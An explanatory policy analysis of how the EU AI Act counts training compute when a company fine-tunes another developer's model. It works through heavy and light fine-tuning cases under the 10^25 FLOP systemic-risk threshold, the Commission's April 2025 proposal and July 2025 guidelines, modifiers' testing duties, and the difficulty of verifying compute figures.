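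Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the definitions often leave it unclear whether a change affects the model or the rest of the system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treating everything else as part of the system. Under that definition, fine-tuning would usually change the model, while adding an output filter would change only the rest of the system.

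In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a hiring system replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the system's predictions. Whether this is a substantial modification of the system depends on what the vendor's original assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

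## Does the original model's training compute count against the fine-tuner?

A modifier that counts as a provider also has to know which tier of duties applies to it. The stricter tier starts at 10^25 FLOP, and the firm in Ghent is below that whether or not the original training compute counts. Even if the developer trained the eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that took only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and fine-tuning on the contracts adds almost nothing. The question matters for companies that fine-tune the largest models, or models just below the threshold, because they may exceed it only if the original developer's compute counts too.

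### How a model enters the stricter tier

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official consolidated text from July 2026, a model is in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), the Commission presumes that a model has them when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that figure but had not done so by July 2026.

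Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this argument doesn't suspend the provider's duties, and safeguards are not a ground for exemption. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can put the model in the systemic-risk tier anyway and fine the provider.

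The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII for designations under the second route. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The final annex still omits the word "cumulative". SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), a copy of the version in the EU's Official Journal, refers to "the amount of computation used for training the model", as the December 2023 draft did, and Prighter's *Annex XIII* has the same wording. The omission probably matters little. Compute is only one criterion for designation. Another is the number of parameters, which fine-tuning normally leaves unchanged. The Commission could therefore designate a fine-tuned model without settling what "cumulative" means.

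### Two readings of "cumulative"

Only recital 111 explains the word. In the AI Act Service Desk's copy of the recital, the total includes compute used for work meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Synthetic data generation is the use of a model to produce training material, so the total also includes compute that does not adjust the new model's own parameters.

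The recital doesn't specify whose deployment ends the count. It could be the developer's first release or the modifier's later one.

On one reading, the compute used to train the base model counts toward the fine-tuned model's total. Article 51(2) supports this because it refers to a model and "its training" and mentions no company. The recital's first example of training compute is pre-training, and the only pre-training a fine-tuned model has had is the original developer's. The reading also fits the threshold's purpose, because legislators chose compute as a stand-in for capability, and a fine-tuned model keeps most of its base model's capabilities. If each company's compute were counted separately, two companies could each contribute 6 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model and neither would exceed the 10^25 threshold.

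On the other reading, the count covers one provider's development work up to release, and a later modifier's count starts from zero. The words "prior to deployment" give this some support, since the developer has already released the base model when the modifier starts work. Recital 112 also supports it, because it assumes that providers plan their compute in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. That describes a company planning its own training run, whereas a modifier has planned only the fine-tuning and may not know how much compute the developer used. Starting from zero also fits recital 109, which limits a modifier's duties to the modification.

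However, this second reading has a serious problem. The modifier only has compute to count if the fine-tuned model is legally a new model, because otherwise the modifier isn't its provider. But a new model is deployed after the fine-tuning, and the developer's pre-training also happened before that deployment. The phrase "prior to deployment" therefore doesn't clearly exclude the base model's compute in that case.

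Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) take the first view in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. When training is split between providers, as in large-scale further training of an existing model, they recommend notification once it is reasonably certain that the original training and the enhancement will together exceed the threshold. They also warn that the term "cumulative" needs further clarification.

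The first reading is the better one, but it is harsh if everyone who fine-tunes a model is a provider. Someone who made a tiny change to a very large model would then have all the duties of the stricter tier.

### Two worked cases

Suppose one company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, about 22% of the original compute. The resulting model exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the two amounts are added, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Another company takes a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^21, or 0.005% of the original compute. This model exceeds the threshold only if the base model's compute counts.

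| | Heavy fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Count follows the model | 1.1 × 10^25: over | Just above 2 × 10^25: over |
| Count starts from zero | 2 × 10^24: under | 10^21: under |
| April 2025 proposal | Modifier is a provider in the stricter tier | Modifier is not a provider |
| July 2025 guidelines | Modifier is probably not a provider | Modifier is not a provider |

The light case is realistic. Erben and colleagues discuss Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI made by further training an existing model. They estimate that one stage of this work, which taught the model to prefer more useful answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model. A small company could manage even 10^21 FLOP, which would take eight Nvidia H100 chips less than four days at 40% of their peak speed.

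In its April 2025 consultation, the European Commission proposed different tests depending on whether the base model was already above the compute threshold for systemic risk. If it was below the threshold, a modifier had to add its own compute to the original developer's, provided it knew the developer's figure or could reasonably be expected to. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed such a base model for systemic risk. If the base model was already above the threshold, only the modifier's own compute counted, and it had to exceed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which excluded light fine-tuning.

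The July guidelines dropped the special rule for base models below the 10^25 threshold. The first question is now whether the modifier counts as a provider at all, and the indicative criterion is a third of the original model's training compute. The heavy fine-tuning used 22%, so the company would normally not have to notify the European Commission. The developer doesn't have to notify it either, because its own model stayed below 10^25. If the developer had done the same fine-tuning itself, the Commission would have treated both stages as part of one model's lifecycle, and the developer would have had to notify it.

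This looks like a gap, and the April proposal had covered it. The Commission could still argue that the company is a provider, because the one-third mark is only an indication that a change is significant. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, which weakens that argument. The Commission could also designate the model under Annex XIII, but it would still have to identify a provider to carry out the duties.

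The result changes if the company doesn't know the developer's compute figure and can't estimate it. For a base model outside the stricter tier, the guidelines then replace the threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^22. The heavy fine-tuning is far above that, so the company becomes a provider because the developer didn't disclose its figure. The company would then need that same figure to find out whether its model is in the stricter tier.

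The answer for light fine-tuning is the same under either threshold. The company used 10^21 FLOP, far below both a third of the original compute (about 7 × 10^24 FLOP) and the fallback for base models with systemic risk (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP).

### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, the base model's compute does count once a modifier is a provider. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, as in fine-tuning, the compute used to produce those weights is included in the new model's cumulative total. If the heavy fine-tuning had used 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^24, it would have passed the one-third mark, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 would have put the new model in the stricter tier. This result follows from the guidelines' counting rules, but the guidelines don't include such an example, and their section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only base models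 already in that tier.

A provider must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, for safety testing, and for failed experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge.

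The compute count can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation. A company that fine-tunes a very large model therefore has that model's training compute added to its total, while a company that trains a smaller model to imitate the large one does not. This makes compute an awkward measure of capability, because the smaller model also gets much of its ability from the larger one.

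Erben and colleagues would count compute somewhat differently when a developer combines models. If ten models were each trained with 10^25 FLOP, they suggest counting only the largest model's compute, because the combination doesn't have ten times the capability. They concede that this could let developers hide compute. The suggestion need not conflict with their view on training split between providers, because fine-tuning adds new training to a model instead of just combining finished ones.

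They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of activities that make up less than 20% of the total. The heavy fine-tuning is 18% of the total, so it could fall under this exception even though it takes the model over the threshold. The authority could still ask for the fine-tuning to be counted, but would first have to know about it.

### Repeating the adversarial tests

In June 2024, Bertuzzi asked whether someone who modifies a model with systemic risk has to repeat its red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model). He thought the Act left this unclear even for a company that only alters the model's weights. Recital 109 can support either answer, because it limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, but it is unclear whether that limit applies to the additional obligations for models with systemic risk.

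The AI Office said in April 2025 that any modifier that became the provider of a model with systemic risk would have duties extending beyond the modification. The modifier would have to conduct the risk assessment "anew" for the modified model, taking account of any available information about the original.

The July guidelines omit the word "anew" but reach much the same result. They apply recital 109's limit to the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. They mention no such limit when they require the provider of a modified model with systemic risk to comply with the duties of the stricter tier. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, summarises modifiers' obligations as "limited to the modification", which is right for Article 53 but too broad for Article 55.

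The answer to Bertuzzi's question therefore depends almost entirely on the one-third criterion. A company that uses 10^21 FLOP to remove the safeguards from the model in the light case probably doesn't have to test anything under these rules. If it used 7 × 10^24, it would have to evaluate and attack the whole model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies the original developer should consider smaller changes in its own assessment, for example by testing how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards.

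In April the AI Office assumed, without offering evidence, that no modification by another company had yet changed systemic risk significantly. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after further training that used about 2% of its original training compute. Better arithmetic is not a systemic risk, but a dangerous ability might improve with as little extra compute. They also think that techniques like the one used on Tülu 405B can significantly improve particular capabilities relevant to systemic risk.

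Requiring a full assessment after every small change would be excessive. A modifier could reuse the developer's results where its own training is unlikely to have changed them, and repeat the tests where it might have. The April wording on available information would have allowed at least some of this reuse, but only for modifiers above the threshold.

### Finding out the base model's compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) repeats the usual argument for compute thresholds, that compute can be measured early and outsiders can verify it. This argument holds reasonably well for a developer planning its own training run, but a fine-tuner has to work out how much compute somebody else used in a run that may have finished years earlier.

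The AI Office's formula estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each training token. The parameter count is easy to find in an openly released model, but the developer may not have published the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters would have used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but about 1.3 × 10^25 if it was trained on 30 trillion, which is above it.

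The guidelines accept any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30% of its estimate. This margin is wide enough to matter in close cases. In the heavy example, the true total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but an honest estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 would be within the margin and below the threshold.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a modifier should be able to check whether its base model is in the stricter tier. The list doesn't help if the base model is just below the compute threshold, because the modifier needs to know how much more compute it can use before reaching that threshold.

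Regulators also have trouble checking the figures. Erben and colleagues want providers to report two estimates, one based on the hardware and running time and the other on the model's size and training data. Across 23 comparisons, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also suggest using data from cloud companies, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but they expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new legal frameworks or international agreements.

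For a modified model, the hardware records may be split between two companies. The AI Office can ask the original developer for its documentation, which should include the training compute. But if the base model is open-source and below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its developer may be exempt from preparing that documentation. Under the guidelines, developers should monitor whether they are approaching the threshold, but they aren't asked to give their compute figure to whoever fine-tunes the model.
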